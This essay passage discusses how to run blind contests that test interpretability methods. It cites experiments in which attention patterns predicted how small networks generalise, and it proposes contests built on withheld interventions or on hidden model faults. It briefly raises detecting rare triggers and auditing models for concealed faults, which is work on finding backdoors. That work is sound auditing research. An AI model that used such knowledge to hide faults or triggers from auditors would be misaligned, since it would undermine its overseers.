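The experiment needed to check a protein prediction may take months, but an interpretability researcher who has a network's weights can run it on any input in seconds. A contest in interpretability therefore has to hide the inputs or require entrants to predict without running the network on them. The second rule would be artificial for ordinary inputs, but it makes sense for situations that nobody can easily try in advance, such as a rare trigger.

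The bracket-classifying networks provide the best evidence that such predictions are possible. Their attention patterns on familiar strings usually indicated which rule they would apply to new ones. Li and colleagues found a similar result in 79 networks trained to turn English statements into questions. The networks could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since both rules produced the same questions from the training sentences. The rules produced different questions from new sentences, and the networks' attention patterns again indicated which rule they would follow.

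Disabling components was less informative. In the networks that formed questions, it did not change the behaviour on new sentences, even though the attention patterns had predicted that behaviour. A good prediction does not prove that a researcher has found the mechanism. The pattern may only accompany the rule, and may not do so in networks trained differently. Li and colleagues accept this and compare their approach to finding an inherited trait that goes along with another. They also cite two studies in which causal analysis helped predict errors on unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence does not rule out either approach.

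The bracket experiment also showed why the new inputs have to differ from the familiar ones. Some networks classified at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly but judged the new ones only by their first bracket. That rule would have misclassified half of the negative examples among the familiar strings, so the networks must have used something else there, and a test on more strings of that kind would have missed the first-bracket rule. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

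These experiments were not blind, because the researchers had trained the networks and could see their behaviour on the new inputs. They also relied on comparing many small networks trained on the same task, but an auditor usually has one large model and cannot train hundreds like it.

A contest could instead test a proposed mechanism more directly by asking entrants to predict the effects of altering a network's activations. The organisers would have to withhold entire interventions, whereas the CausalBench challenge withheld only some of the cells for each knocked-down gene. They would also have to avoid alterations that push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

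A developer who discovers a real fault in an ordinary model could also keep it secret until several teams have examined the model. This would be closer to predicting an unpublished protein structure, but the developer would know only one of the model's faults, whereas a measured structure gives the position of nearly every amino acid. If a team reported a different fault, someone would have to check whether it was real before counting it as an error. Such a contest could show which methods miss a known fault, but measuring how often they raise false alarms would be much harder.
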